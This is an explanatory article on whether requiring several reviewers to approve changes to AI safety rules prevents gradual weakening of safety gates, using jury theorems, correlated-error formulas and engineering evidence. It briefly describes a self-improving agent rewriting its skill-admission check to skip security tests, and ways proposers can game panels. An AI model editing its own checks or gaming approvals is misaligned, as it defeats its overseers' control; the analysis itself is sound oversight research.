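# Multi-evaluator approval for changes to AI safety rules: does it prevent gate erosion?

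## What safety gates are and how they weaken

Companies that build advanced AI systems use safety rules, which are written policies or technical settings that limit what an AI system, or the company building it, may do. Many of these rules work through a safety gate, a check that a model, action or update must pass before it goes ahead. For example, a company might refuse to release a new model until its protections meet a certain standard, or run a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons.

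Developers often change these rules because a model gains new abilities, users complain about refusals, or a test turns out to measure the wrong thing. These are reasonable grounds for a change, but any change can weaken a gate. Multi-evaluator approval is one proposed protection. It requires that several reviewers approve a change and that someone record the decision before the change takes effect. A reviewer (or evaluator) can be a person, a group or an AI model. Part of the appeal is that banks and software companies have long used similar arrangements, but it is much less clear that this one suits the way AI safety rules weaken.

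### Three kinds of safety rule

The most visible rules are in safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. This rule is a gate, but its strictness depends heavily on how "sufficiently" is interpreted, and an edit to a definition or a footnote can change what the gate requires without changing the main sentence. Such edits are common. Anthropic's equivalent, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, went from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.3 in May 2026.

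Other rules are settings in safeguards that are already running, such as the list of permissions an AI agent holds, the suite of tests a new version must pass, or the threshold at which a classifier blocks a request. A classifier here is a smaller AI system that monitors a larger one for dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when the biology classifier on the company's model Claude Fable 5 is triggered, the system passes the request to a less capable model. The classifier also blocks a band of requests that are very likely harmless, which the company calls a safety margin. Anthropic can widen that margin to be surer of catching harmful requests, as it did for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, but a wider margin also blocks more harmless requests. When Anthropic redeployed the model with a new cybersecurity classifier,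 it acknowledged that the classifier flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging.

A gate's settings also include who has to pass it, so exchanges can go unscreened without anyone changing a threshold. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported on a large group of exchanges that the company's classifiers never screened.

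The remaining kind of rule is the acceptance test inside an AI agent that updates itself. Some agents write new skills for themselves, revise their own instructions or retrain on their own output, and something has to decide which of these updates to keep. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, ask whether an automated gate can make that decision reliably at all. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, gives the gate a formal definition. At each step *n* the system proposes a change to its own parameters, and the gate accepts or rejects it. Two numbers describe how well the gate does:

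- δₙ, the false acceptance rate, is the probability that the gate accepts a change that is in fact unsafe.
- TPRₙ, the true positive rate, is the probability that it accepts a change that is in fact safe.

A gate that rejects every change has a δ of zero and is perfectly safe, but its TPR is also zero, so the system never improves. Scrivens therefore requires the sum of δₙ over all steps to stay finite while the sum of TPRₙ grows without limit. Human reviewers can make the same two kinds of error, accepting a harmful change (a wrong approval) or blocking a good one (a wrong rejection).

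*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes an agent runtime that may tighten its own policy automatically but needs a human to merge any change that loosens it. The part that proposes improvements can write only policy rules, so it cannot edit the tests used to evaluate it. Soni both built and tested the system, so this is better evidence that the design is workable than that it would hold up elsewhere. Such a restriction guards against a danger that *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) singles out, in which an agent rewrites its procedure for admitting skills so that it skips the security checks. Every later update then gets less scrutiny, whereas keeping one unsafe skill causes misbehavior only on the tasks where the agent uses that skill.

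### Erosion and justified revision

Gate erosion is the weakening of a safety gate through changes that were each approved. The label is descriptive, not an established technical term. The closest term in the literature is Gong and colleagues' "safety-property erosion," in which successive updates weaken a previously reliable constraint even as the system gets better at its tasks. That term mostly covers changes in a system's behavior, such as a model refusing dangerous requests less reliably after further training, whereas gate erosion is a weakening of the check itself. An outsider who tricks a classifier or an employee who ignores the rules bypasses a gate without eroding it.

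Loosening a rule is not always erosion, because some rules are wrong or out of date. The first version of Anthropic's policy called for evaluations every three months. The company finished one round three days late, then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes evaluations worse. That is a valid reason, although relaxing a deadline just after missing it can look self-serving. Frequent but rushed evaluations are not obviously safer than good ones done half as often.

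A useful test for gate erosion is whether the new rule lets through harm that the old one stopped, without a matching gain or replacement. The direction of the change cannot settle the question.

To illustrate the test, suppose a company runs a classifier that scores each request from 0 to 1 for likely biological misuse and blocks anything that scores 0.50 or more. The product team finds that it refuses too many harmless requests and asks to raise the threshold to 0.60. Requests that score at least 0.50 but less than 0.60 would then get an answer. Say there are 1,000 of these a day, with 995 from students, nurses and people who are just curious, and 5 from people who want something dangerous.

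The new threshold lets through those five requests, which the old one stopped. If a separate filter on the model's answers reliably catches them, the company has replaced the protection it gave up, and the change is not erosion. If nothing else catches them, somebody has to decide whether answering the other 995 questions justifies answering those five. For most topics it easily would, but for biological weapons it might not. In practice the decision is harder, because nobody knows that the number is five. Dangerous requests score in the middle of the range because they look a lot like innocent ones.

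Gong and colleagues offer a way to measure part of this. They compare a system before and after an update while holding the yardstick still:

Δr = r(after; J\*, E\*) − r(before; J\*, E\*)

Here r is the measured risk, J\* is a reference evaluator and E\* is a test environment, with both J\* and E\* held fixed between the two measurements. A positive Δr means that measured risk went up. The same subtraction works for a gate. If the company keeps 100 known harmful requests on file, and 3 get past the classifier at a threshold of 0.50 but 5 get past at 0.60, then Δr is 0.05 − 0.03, or two percentage points. This estimates the added harm only to the extent that the requests on file represent it, and it doesn't measure whether the gain from the change justifies that harm.

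Anthropic faced a real version of the invented team's problem when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. In August 2026, it rewrote the rules that the classifier learns from, retrained it, and checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful content. This cut the number of biology requests that fell back to the weaker model by about 85%. Raising a threshold means that fewer harmless requests are blocked but more harmful ones get through, whereas retraining can make the classifier better at telling them apart. The Fable 5 update therefore looks like justified revision, but the 85% measures only the reduction in blocking, and "generally" leaves unclear how much harmful content the new version misses.

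It is hard to tell whether some changes count as erosion. In May 2025 Anthropic published version 2.2 of its policy, which amended a footnote about ASL-3, the security standard for its more dangerous models. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the thieves it had to withstand. The new footnote also excluded sophisticated insiders whom no state had compromised. Anthropic described the revision as minor, but on paper it clearly narrows the protection. Whether that amounts to erosion depends on how many employees count as sophisticated insiders and what other defences apply to them, and outsiders can't easily judge either.

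This difficulty affects any attempt to count erosion from the public record. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of AI companies' frameworks commitment by commitment. A change counted as material if it altered the scope, the threshold, the responsible actor, the strength of the obligation, the disclosure or the consequence. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. But the coding captures whether a commitment binds the company less tightly, and a looser commitment does not necessarily let more harm through. Zhu also counted 173 new commitments separately, and some of these may replace what the companies removed. AI models did much of the coding, and no human checked it independently of the author, so the exact share is also somewhat uncertain.

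Others have reached similar conclusions by reading the documents. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that a panel of outside reviewers accused four leading developers of "moving the goalposts" on earlier promises to pause. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also found commitments that had weakened without clear justification. It acknowledges that some changes may correct a badly calibrated rule, but notes that outsiders cannot tell adaptation from weakening without change logs.

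### How a change goes through approval

Approval by several reviewers is meant to force somebody to answer these questions before the change happens. Versions of the process differ, but the basic sequence has six steps, and the invented threshold request can go through all of them.

1. The proposer, who may be a person, a team or an AI system, writes down the exact change: the threshold goes from 0.50 to 0.60, on these products, from this date.
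2. The proposer supplies evidence. For the classifier this would include a sample of the requests that would newly pass, and results on known harmful requests at both settings. Soni's runtime is strict about this step and automatically closes any proposal that does not predict its own effects.
3. Several reviewers judge the proposal separately, ideally before they hear each other's opinions.
4. An approval rule combines their verdicts. Perhaps all must agree, or a majority must, or any one of them may veto. (Unanimity and a veto differ when a reviewer stays silent: under unanimity silence blocks the change, and under a veto it lets the change through.)
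5. Someone records what changed, who asked for it, on what evidence and with whose approval. A lasting record of this kind is an audit trail.
6. Some time later, someone checks the result against a fixed baseline, an earlier version of the rule or test that the company has kept unchanged. Here that would mean running the same harmful requests at 0.50 and 0.60 again, to see whether the predictions held.

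Separating roles matters more than adding people. Gong and colleagues argue that the power to approve an update should be separate from the ability to propose one, and that a change to the checking procedure needs approval from an authority that the change cannot modify or replace. People can also easily mistake consultation for approval. Anthropic asked internal and external experts for feedback on the Fable 5 biology update, which is a good idea, but experts who give feedback may not be able to block an update.

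### Two keys

Multi-evaluator approval descends from two-person control. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* traces that practice through safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons, including a drawer of missile launch codes secured with two padlocks. Computer security calls the same idea "separation of privilege". When a lock needs two keys, different people can hold them, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it.

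Software companies apply this to code. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for protecting software against tampering. Its Level 4 requires two trusted people to review every change to a protected branch, the official copy of the code, so that no one can change it alone. The standard's maintainers called two-party review their strongest control against many of the ways an attacker might modify source code, but SLSA (2025) also records that the requirement was controversial because a project with a single maintainer has no second reviewer.

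AI companies adopted the practice as a security measure. In *Frontier Model Security* (2023), Anthropic called two-party control necessary for securing advanced AI systems and recommended it for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models. It cited the examples of two-key vaults and multi-party review in manufacturing, food safety, medical devices and finance. In practice, no employee has standing access to critical systems. Anyone who needs access asks a coworker, gives a business reason and gets it for a limited time. Anthropic said the measure was meant to protect against insiders and the most advanced outside attackers.

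In those threats, one person does something a colleague would refuse to go along with, or makes a mistake a colleague would catch. Requiring a second person's approval works well against them, but it does much less if the second person agrees with the first. SLSA's *Source integrity threats* acknowledges that the standard does not cover collusion between two trusted people, or a producer who submits bad code while following all the proper processes.

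Gates can erode without collusion. In the threshold example, the product manager and the safety engineer may have read the same complaints, looked at the same sample of requests, and both signed because they sincerely believed that the band between 0.50 and 0.60 was harmless. Real revisions may often be like this, although motives are hard to establish from documents. Zhu found that companies announce strengthened commitments more readily than weakened ones, but declines to infer intent and suggests that the people who write the announcements may simply be keen on the new measures. Two signatures are good evidence that the band is harmless only if the second reviewer was likely to notice what the first one missed, which depends on how much the two tend to make the same mistakes.

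## How much each extra reviewer adds when errors are shared

The standard argument for asking several people instead of one comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to groups that settle a yes-or-no question by majority vote. If every member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent, then a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one (ignoring ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. If each reviewer judges 80% of proposals correctly, the group's accuracy rises quickly with size, to about 90% with three reviewers and about 98% with nine.

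Independence here means that knowing one reviewer got a case wrong doesn't help you predict whether another did. Reviewers who vote in secret and never talk to each other may still not be independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence each other can still share evidence, concepts and methods, or even a noisy room, and anything that misleads one of them is likely to mislead the others.

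Suppose the product manager and the safety engineer from the threshold example never speak to each other, but review the same sample of requests for each of many harmful proposals. In four cases out of five the sample is sound, and each reviewer wrongly approves only 7.5% of the proposals. In the remaining fifth the sample is misleading, and each wrongly approves 70%. Overall, each reviewer wrongly approves 20% of harmful changes. If their errors were independent, both would approve the same harmful change 4% of the time. Because they share the sample, both approve it just over 10% of the time.

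Even a very large panel deciding by majority vote would approve about 20% of harmful changes, the same as one reviewer working alone, because it would get nearly all the soundly sampled proposals right and nearly all those with misleading samples wrong. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that Condorcet's two assumptions, competence and independence, are not justified at the same time. In this example, the two reviewers' errors are independent only once we know which sample they saw, but for some samples they are wrong more often than right.

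Later theorems allow for correlated votes, for example by modeling an opinion leader whom the others sometimes copy or by using correlations between pairs of voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports some results in which majorities decide better as votes become more independent, and others in which larger groups beat smaller ones despite some dependence. It rejects the idea that a huge group becomes infallible, because a group cannot reliably do better than the evidence its members share. Discussion makes reviewers' errors more alike, but it usually leaves each reviewer better informed. Collecting separate verdicts beforehand records their independent opinions without giving up the benefits of discussion.

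### Two reviewers

For two reviewers, the overlap has an exact formula. Call their wrong-approval rates p₁ and p₂. The error correlation, ρ, measures how far the two err on the same cases, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the formula for pairs of AI models, but it holds for any two reviewers:

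P(both wrongly approve) = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁·p₂ is the overlap that would occur by chance. The rest is the additional overlap from shared mistakes. The total can never exceed the error rate of the better reviewer, since two people cannot both approve a harmful change that one of them rejects. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of error rates of 10% and 5%, where the joint rate is 0.5% if the errors are independent and 5% if the better reviewer's errors are all shared. (Because the weaker reviewer also makes mistakes of their own, ρ cannot reach 1 in this example. Its maximum is about 0.69, so a correlation of 0.5 is closer to complete overlap than it looks.)

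In the threshold example both error rates are 20%. Take ρ to be 0.4, close to the average of 0.39 that Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured among nine AI models. Then:

- With independent errors, the joint rate is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.
- With ρ = 0.4, it is 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 10.4%.

Two correlated reviewers still approve only about half as many harmful changes as one reviewer does. The second reviewer catches 48% of the harmful changes that the first approves, compared with the 80% it would catch if their errors were independent. A company that assumed independence would therefore underestimate its risk by a factor of 2.6.

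The independence assumption is more misleading when error rates are small. If each reviewer wrongly approves only 1% of harmful changes, independence implies a joint rate of 0.01%, but at ρ = 0.4 the rate is about 0.41%, roughly 40 times higher. Lowering individual error rates still helps. Halving both reviewers' rates from 20% to 10% while ρ stays at 0.4 reduces the joint rate to 4.6%, close to the 4% that would result from keeping the 20% rates and removing the correlation. A company choosing a second reviewer should therefore be wary of picking someone less competent just because they think differently.

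These are risks per proposal, and they accumulate. Over 20 separate harmful proposals, the chance that at least one gets through is:

- about 99% with one reviewer, who approves 4 of them on average;
- about 56% with two independent reviewers, who together approve 0.8 on average;
- about 89% with two reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.4, who together approve about 2.1 on average.

The calculation assumes that all 20 proposals are harmful, that the error rates and the correlation stay the same, and that mistakes on different proposals are independent. Reviewers with a blind spot may instead approve several similar proposals in a row. Because the mistakes would then cluster, the chance of at least one harmful proposal getting through would be lower, but the average number of mistakes would be the same. The calculation also assumes that proposers do not learn from rejections. A proposer who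 rewords and resubmits until the panel agrees would succeed more often than these figures suggest.

### The price in good changes

Each additional required approval also adds another chance that a good change will be wrongly rejected. Suppose each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of good changes. If both must approve and their errors are independent, they block 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of good changes. If their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.4, they block 15.4%, because they more often wrongly reject the same changes.

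So correlation reduces the price of the second reviewer as well as the benefit. In fact it reduces both in the same proportion. When two reviewers have the same error rate p, adding the second changes the relevant error rate by (1 − ρ)·p(1 − p), downwards for wrong approvals and upwards for wrong rejections. At ρ = 0.4, the company gets 60% of the protection that an independent reviewer would provide and pays 60% of the price in blocked changes. (It still pays the reviewer's full salary.)

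Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the stakes and on how many proposals are harmful. If one in ten is harmful, then with the error rates above, the second reviewer is worth having when the harm from approving a harmful change is more than about five times the benefit of approving a good one, ignoring the reviewer's time. Changes to a biological weapons filter easily meet this condition. It is much less clear that changes to a rule about how often a company publishes its test results would.

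### Comparing approval rules

With three reviewers, there are more ways to combine the verdicts. The table keeps the same error rates, 20% for wrong approvals and 10% for wrong rejections. The "shared" columns assume that all the reviewers reach the same verdict 40% of the time, as if one person had decided for everyone, and judge independently the rest of the time. This gives any two reviewers' verdicts a correlation of 0.4.

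| Approval rule | Harmful changes approved, independent errors | Harmful changes approved, shared errors | Good changes blocked, independent errors | Good changes blocked, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Two, both must approve | 4% | 10.4% | 19% | 15.4% |
| Three, all must approve | 0.8% | 8.5% | 27.1% | 20.3% |
| Three, majority must approve | 10.4% | 14.2% | 2.8% | 5.7% |
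| Three, one approval is enough | 48.8% | 37.3% | 0.1% | 4.1% |

Shared errors make every rule perform more like the single reviewer in the top row. They also make a third reviewer much less worthwhile than a second. Under unanimity with shared errors, adding a second reviewer cuts wrong approvals by 9.6 percentage points and adds 5.4 points of wrong rejections. Adding a third cuts wrong approvals by only another 1.9 points and adds another 4.9 points of wrong rejections. On these assumptions, no number of additional reviewers could bring wrong approvals below 8%.

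A majority rule is the natural choice when the two kinds of error are about equally bad. It blocks few good changes, but it approves many more harmful ones than unanimity does, and it lets weak reviewers outvote a good one. Under unanimity, adding a weak reviewer can block many good changes, but it cannot increase wrong approvals if the other reviewers judge exactly as they did before.

Allowing any reviewer to veto a change gives the same results as requiring unanimous approval, as long as everyone votes. Suppose that each of two independent reviewers fails to answer 10% of the time, regardless of the change's merits. If silence blocks a change, as it does under unanimity, the pair approves 3.2% of harmful changes and blocks 34% of good ones. If silence counts as consent, as it does under a veto, the pair approves 7.8% of harmful changes and blocks 17% of good ones. The veto therefore lets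 through more than twice as many harmful changes, though a company with overworked reviewers might find it much more convenient.

The rule can also depend on the direction of the change, so that one reviewer can approve tightening a gate but everyone must approve loosening it. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* describes an old example of a one-sided rule in the Sanhedrin, the capital court of Talmudic law, which could acquit by a majority of one but needed a majority of two to convict. Soni's runtime goes further by tightening its own policy automatically but requiring a human to loosen it.

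With three independent reviewers, such a rule approves only 0.8% of harmful loosenings, but it also rejects 27% of good ones. If the reviewers are equally bad at spotting pointless tightenings, which block harmless requests without making anyone safer, the rule approves nearly half of those. Over time, the gate drifts towards being too strict. That may be acceptable for biological weapons, where wrongly allowing a request is much worse than wrongly blocking one, but it would be a nuisance for a coding filter.

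A one-sided rule also requires somebody to decide which changes count as tightening. Retraining a classifier, for example, can make it stricter about some requests and more lenient about others. A proposer who gets a loosening labelled as a tightening needs only one approval, so the safe approach is to treat any mixed or doubtful change as a loosening.

### The effective number of reviewers

A common way to summarize the overlap in a larger panel is its effective number of reviewers, the number of fully independent reviewers who would carry as much information as the actual panel. For *n* reviewers with an average pairwise correlation of ρ:

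effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance, or random scatter, of an average. The average of *n* independent votes has a variance *n* times smaller than that of a single vote. A positive correlation ρ between the votes multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The effective number of reviewers is the number of independent votes that would produce the same variance. At ρ = 0.4, two reviewers are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, three to about 1.7, nine to about 2.1, and a hundred to less than 2.5. The upper limit is 1/ρ, so a company that wants the equivalent of five independent reviewers needs a correlation below 0.2, however many people it hires.

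The effective number of reviewers describes averaged votes, so it is a reasonable guide to how much information a panel's overall score contains. A unanimity rule wrongly approves a harmful change only when every reviewer is wrong at once, and the effective number alone doesn't determine how often that happens. With more than two reviewers, pairwise correlations don't determine it either. For example, if three reviewers each wrongly approve 20% of harmful changes, with a correlation of 0.4 between each pair's errors, their effective number is 1.7. But all three could approve as few as 0.8% of harmful changes or as many as 10.4%, depending on how their errors overlap.

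At the low end, two reviewers often fail together but the third nearly always catches the mistake, while at the high end the third fails whenever the other two do. The table's assumption gives 8.5%. The misleading samples from earlier give 6.9%, with almost the same pairwise correlation.

Kohli's data show the gap. The nine AI models had an effective number of 2.18 and were wrong about 32% of the time on average. Treating them as 2.18 independent judges would predict that all nine are wrong on 8.6% of questions, but the actual figure was 5.1%. That estimate was too pessimistic here, but assuming full independence would have been far too optimistic, predicting less than one such question in a thousand. A company that relies on unanimity should count the cases in which the whole panel fails instead of inferring the number from an average.

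### Evidence from engineering

Software engineers ran into the same problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority output wins. The method's appeal depended on the versions failing independently. (It may be coming back into fashion. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun experimenting with many versions again now that AI has made programs cheap to write.)

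In 1986, Knight and Leveson published a direct test, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system that decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated cases and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

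Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of those cases. Being taught at the same university does not explain this, because the common faults that Knight and Leveson examined in their preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities.

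Some of the causes would be familiar to anyone who has reviewed a difficult proposal. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in theory but fails in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. The specification did not cause these errors. When asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers.

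Critics argued that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of these faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that none of the critics had tested for independence, and that a NASA-led study of 20 programs written at four universities had since rejected independence too. They also pointed out that seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of two programs could make both fail on the same difficult input. Two reviewers might likewise approve the same bad change for different reasons.

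Redundancy still helped. In the original experiment, a single program failed on average in 0.07% of cases, while a vote among three failed in 0.004%, about 18 times less often. If the programs had failed independently at the recorded rates, the vote would have improved reliability more than 600 times. The programs were small and most of the programmers had little professional experience, so the exact ratio may not carry over to other software, let alone to people judging safety rules. I still expect extra reviewers to help, but less than they would if their errors were independent, because difficult cases are difficult for most people.

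Independence is also hard to measure when failures are rare. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for extremely reliable software. Approval panels make more mistakes than such software, so a company could test a panel by planting harmful proposals among the real ones, though it would need quite a few. With 20 planted proposals, the independent pair from the threshold example would approve about one and the correlated pair about two, which is too small a difference to tell them apart. With 200, they would approve about 8 and 21.

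Engineers who design safety equipment usually allow for dependent failures with a beta factor, β, which is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its backups. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the method to K. N. Fleming in 1975 and call it perhaps the most common approach across industries. For rare failures, β plays nearly the same role as ρ.

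Suppose a safety valve fails on 1% of the occasions when a plant needs it, and the plant installs a second one so that either can do the job. If the valves fail independently, the standard approximation gives about a 0.013% chance that both are out of action when needed. If 10% of each valve's failures come from shared causes (a β of 10%), the chance is about 0.11%, and shared causes account for roughly nine-tenths of it. Switching to three valves of which two must work changes the independent part of the risk but not the shared part, because the model assumes that a common cause disables every valve at once.

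The international standard IEC 61508 sets β with a checklist of 37 questions about matters such as physical separation, diversity and staff training. The answers give values of 0.5% to 5% for logic units and 1% to 10% for sensors and valves. Field data suggest that these values can be too low. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and recommended values of 11% to 20%, where the industry handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. The number of shared failures varied a lot between installations, so even these averages may be wrong for a particular site.

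For approval panels, the habit of looking for what components have in common is more useful than the numbers. Rausand and Lundteigen separate the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor that exposes several components to it, such as the same design, staff or procedures. In the threshold example, the root cause is the unrepresentative sample, and the coupling factor is both reviewers' reliance on it. The company can address the root cause by collecting a better sample, or the coupling factor by having the safety engineer draw a separate one. Adding a third reviewer who reads the original sample would not address either problem.

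### When reviewers anticipate each other's votes

The calculations so far assume that reviewers vote as they would if they were alone. But reviewers may put in less effort when they know that others will check, and even diligent reviewers who want the right outcome can have a reason to vote against their own judgment.

Under unanimity, a reviewer's vote changes the outcome only if everyone else approves. A reviewer with doubts might therefore reason that, if their vote matters, all their colleagues think the change is fine and their own doubts are probably wrong. Suppose half of all proposals are harmful and three reviewers make independent errors at the rates used above. A reviewer whose own analysis points to rejection should think the change is 89% likely to be harmful. If the reviewer assumes that the other two honestly approve, that probability falls to 28%. With four colleagues honestly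 approving instead of two, it falls to 2%.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) built this reasoning into a model of juries in *Convicting the Innocent*. They showed that requiring unanimity can lead to high rates of both wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal, and that the chance of convicting an innocent defendant may rise with the size of the jury. Convicting an innocent defendant corresponds here to approving a harmful change, the error that unanimity is supposed to prevent.

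The experimental evidence is more favorable to unanimity. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) gave people in groups of three or six private information about the right answer. Under unanimity, many voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence, much as the model predicts. Yet the groups produced fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule. The theory also depends on the details of the procedure. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) considers juries that can communicate or end in a mistrial, and identifies conditions under which honest voting is stable and unanimity beats every other rule. An approval panel could adopt both features by letting reviewers talk after they record their initial verdicts and sending split decisions back for more evidence.

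Treating colleagues' approval as evidence is especially dangerous when their errors are correlated, since several approvals based on the same misleading sample are not much better than one. It is even more dangerous if someone has pressured the panel. The Sanhedrin acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. Dewan argues that this rule makes sense if a powerful person may have captured the court, because a captured court convicts unanimously whatever the facts, whereas a dissenting vote shows that the judges were free to disagree.

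The same logic can apply to approvals. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone has pressured all nine reviewers to approve, and the reviewers are otherwise independent. Nine approvals are then only about 8 times as likely for a good change as for a harmful one, while eight approvals and one rejection are about 21,000 times as likely. The second figure is absurdly high because it leaves out shared errors. If harmful proposals sometimes come with misleading samples, as in the earlier example, the ratios fall to about 7 for nine approvals and about 12 for eight approvals and one rejection. The lone rejection still makes the approval more credible, but only on the assumption that pressure never leaves a dissenter. A proposer who knew that reviewers reasoned this way could arrange for a single rejection.

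## AI models as reviewers

An AI model can review a proposal quickly and cheaply, so a company that struggles to get two people to review every change could easily have nine models do it. Developers already use language models to grade other models' answers, filter training data and monitor systems in use. Most of the research on AI reviewers comes from grading answers. It shows fairly clearly how often models make the same mistakes, though mostly on tasks much simpler than approving a change to a safety rule.

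### A panel of nine

The error correlation of 0.39 in the earlier calculations comes from Kohli, who put the same questions to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each item in the main dataset, MNLI, has two sentences, and the model decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, "a woman is walking her dog in the rain" implies that someone is outdoors, contradicts the claim that the woman is asleep, and leaves open whether she is late for work. One hundred people had labeled each item, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

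Kohli used 1,000 items from this dataset and 1,000 each from two related ones, SNLI and AlphaNLI. The task in a fourth set, RewardBench, is to pick the better of two replies to a user. The last column of the table shows how accurate the panel's majority vote would have been if the models had kept their individual error rates but erred independently.

| Dataset | Effective number of reviewers | Majority vote of all nine | Best single model | Majority vote with independent errors |
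|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the main dataset the panel did no better than its best member, and on the other three it did worse. Items that are hard for everyone inevitably cause some overlap, but Kohli found that difficulty, measured by how much the human labelers disagreed, explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall on the main dataset. Even on items where at least 80% of the labelers gave the same answer, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent reviewers.

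The obvious fixes did not help much. Rewording the question, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers barely changed the correlation. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69%. Kohli also tried giving more weight to the more accurate models and estimating each model's reliability from the pattern of votes. The best stable method closed about 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted if the models' errors were independent. All of these tasks have a short list of permitted answers, and Kohli notes that the correlation may differ for open-ended work such as reviewing code.

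### What nine approvals are worth

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the main dataset. They gave the same wrong label on 29 of these and split between the two wrong labels on the other 22. Reviewers who can only approve or reject can't split between wrong answers, so if all nine were wrong about a change that should be rejected, they would approve it unanimously.

If a panel of nine models judged safety-rule changes with this same pattern of errors, requiring all nine to approve would let through 5.1% of harmful changes, compared with about 32% for a typical member working alone. That large improvement is a good reason not to dismiss panels only because their majority vote is disappointing. But all nine models were right on only 29% of the items, so the same rule would block 71% of good changes, which few product teams would tolerate for long.

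On these figures, a good change is about 6 times as likely as a harmful one to be approved unanimously (29% against 5.1%). It is about twice as likely to be approved by a single typical member, and would be more than 700 times as likely to get all nine approvals if they were independent. The eight extra approvals therefore add some evidence, but far less than a company would expect if it assumed independence.

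Disagreement among the models is more useful. In the original three-way task, the models were unanimous on 319 items and right on 91% of them, compared with 63% of the items where at least one model dissented. A company could reasonably send every split verdict to a person, but it would still miss the 9% of unanimous verdicts that were wrong. If the models' errors were independent, only about one unanimous verdict in 5,000 would be wrong.

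People's errors seem to overlap less than the models' do. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent reviewers on the three sentence datasets, about twice as many as the nine models. By the earlier formula, this implies an error correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. But Kohli simulated these panels by drawing ten labels at random from each item's distribution of human answers. This treats the labelers as interchangeable, so it removes any misunderstanding that the same two people would share from one item to the next. Colleagues on a safety team, who have the same training and sit in the same meetings, would probably overlap more. A low correlation is also not always a sign of a good panel, because careless people make scattered mistakes, which lower it.

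### The average reviewer and the best one

Panels of AI models became popular partly because *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024) reported that panels of smaller, diverse models outperformed single large models across six datasets. Kohli argues that the earlier and newer results seem to conflict because the earlier work compared the panel with the average individual model, while the newer work compares it with the best one.

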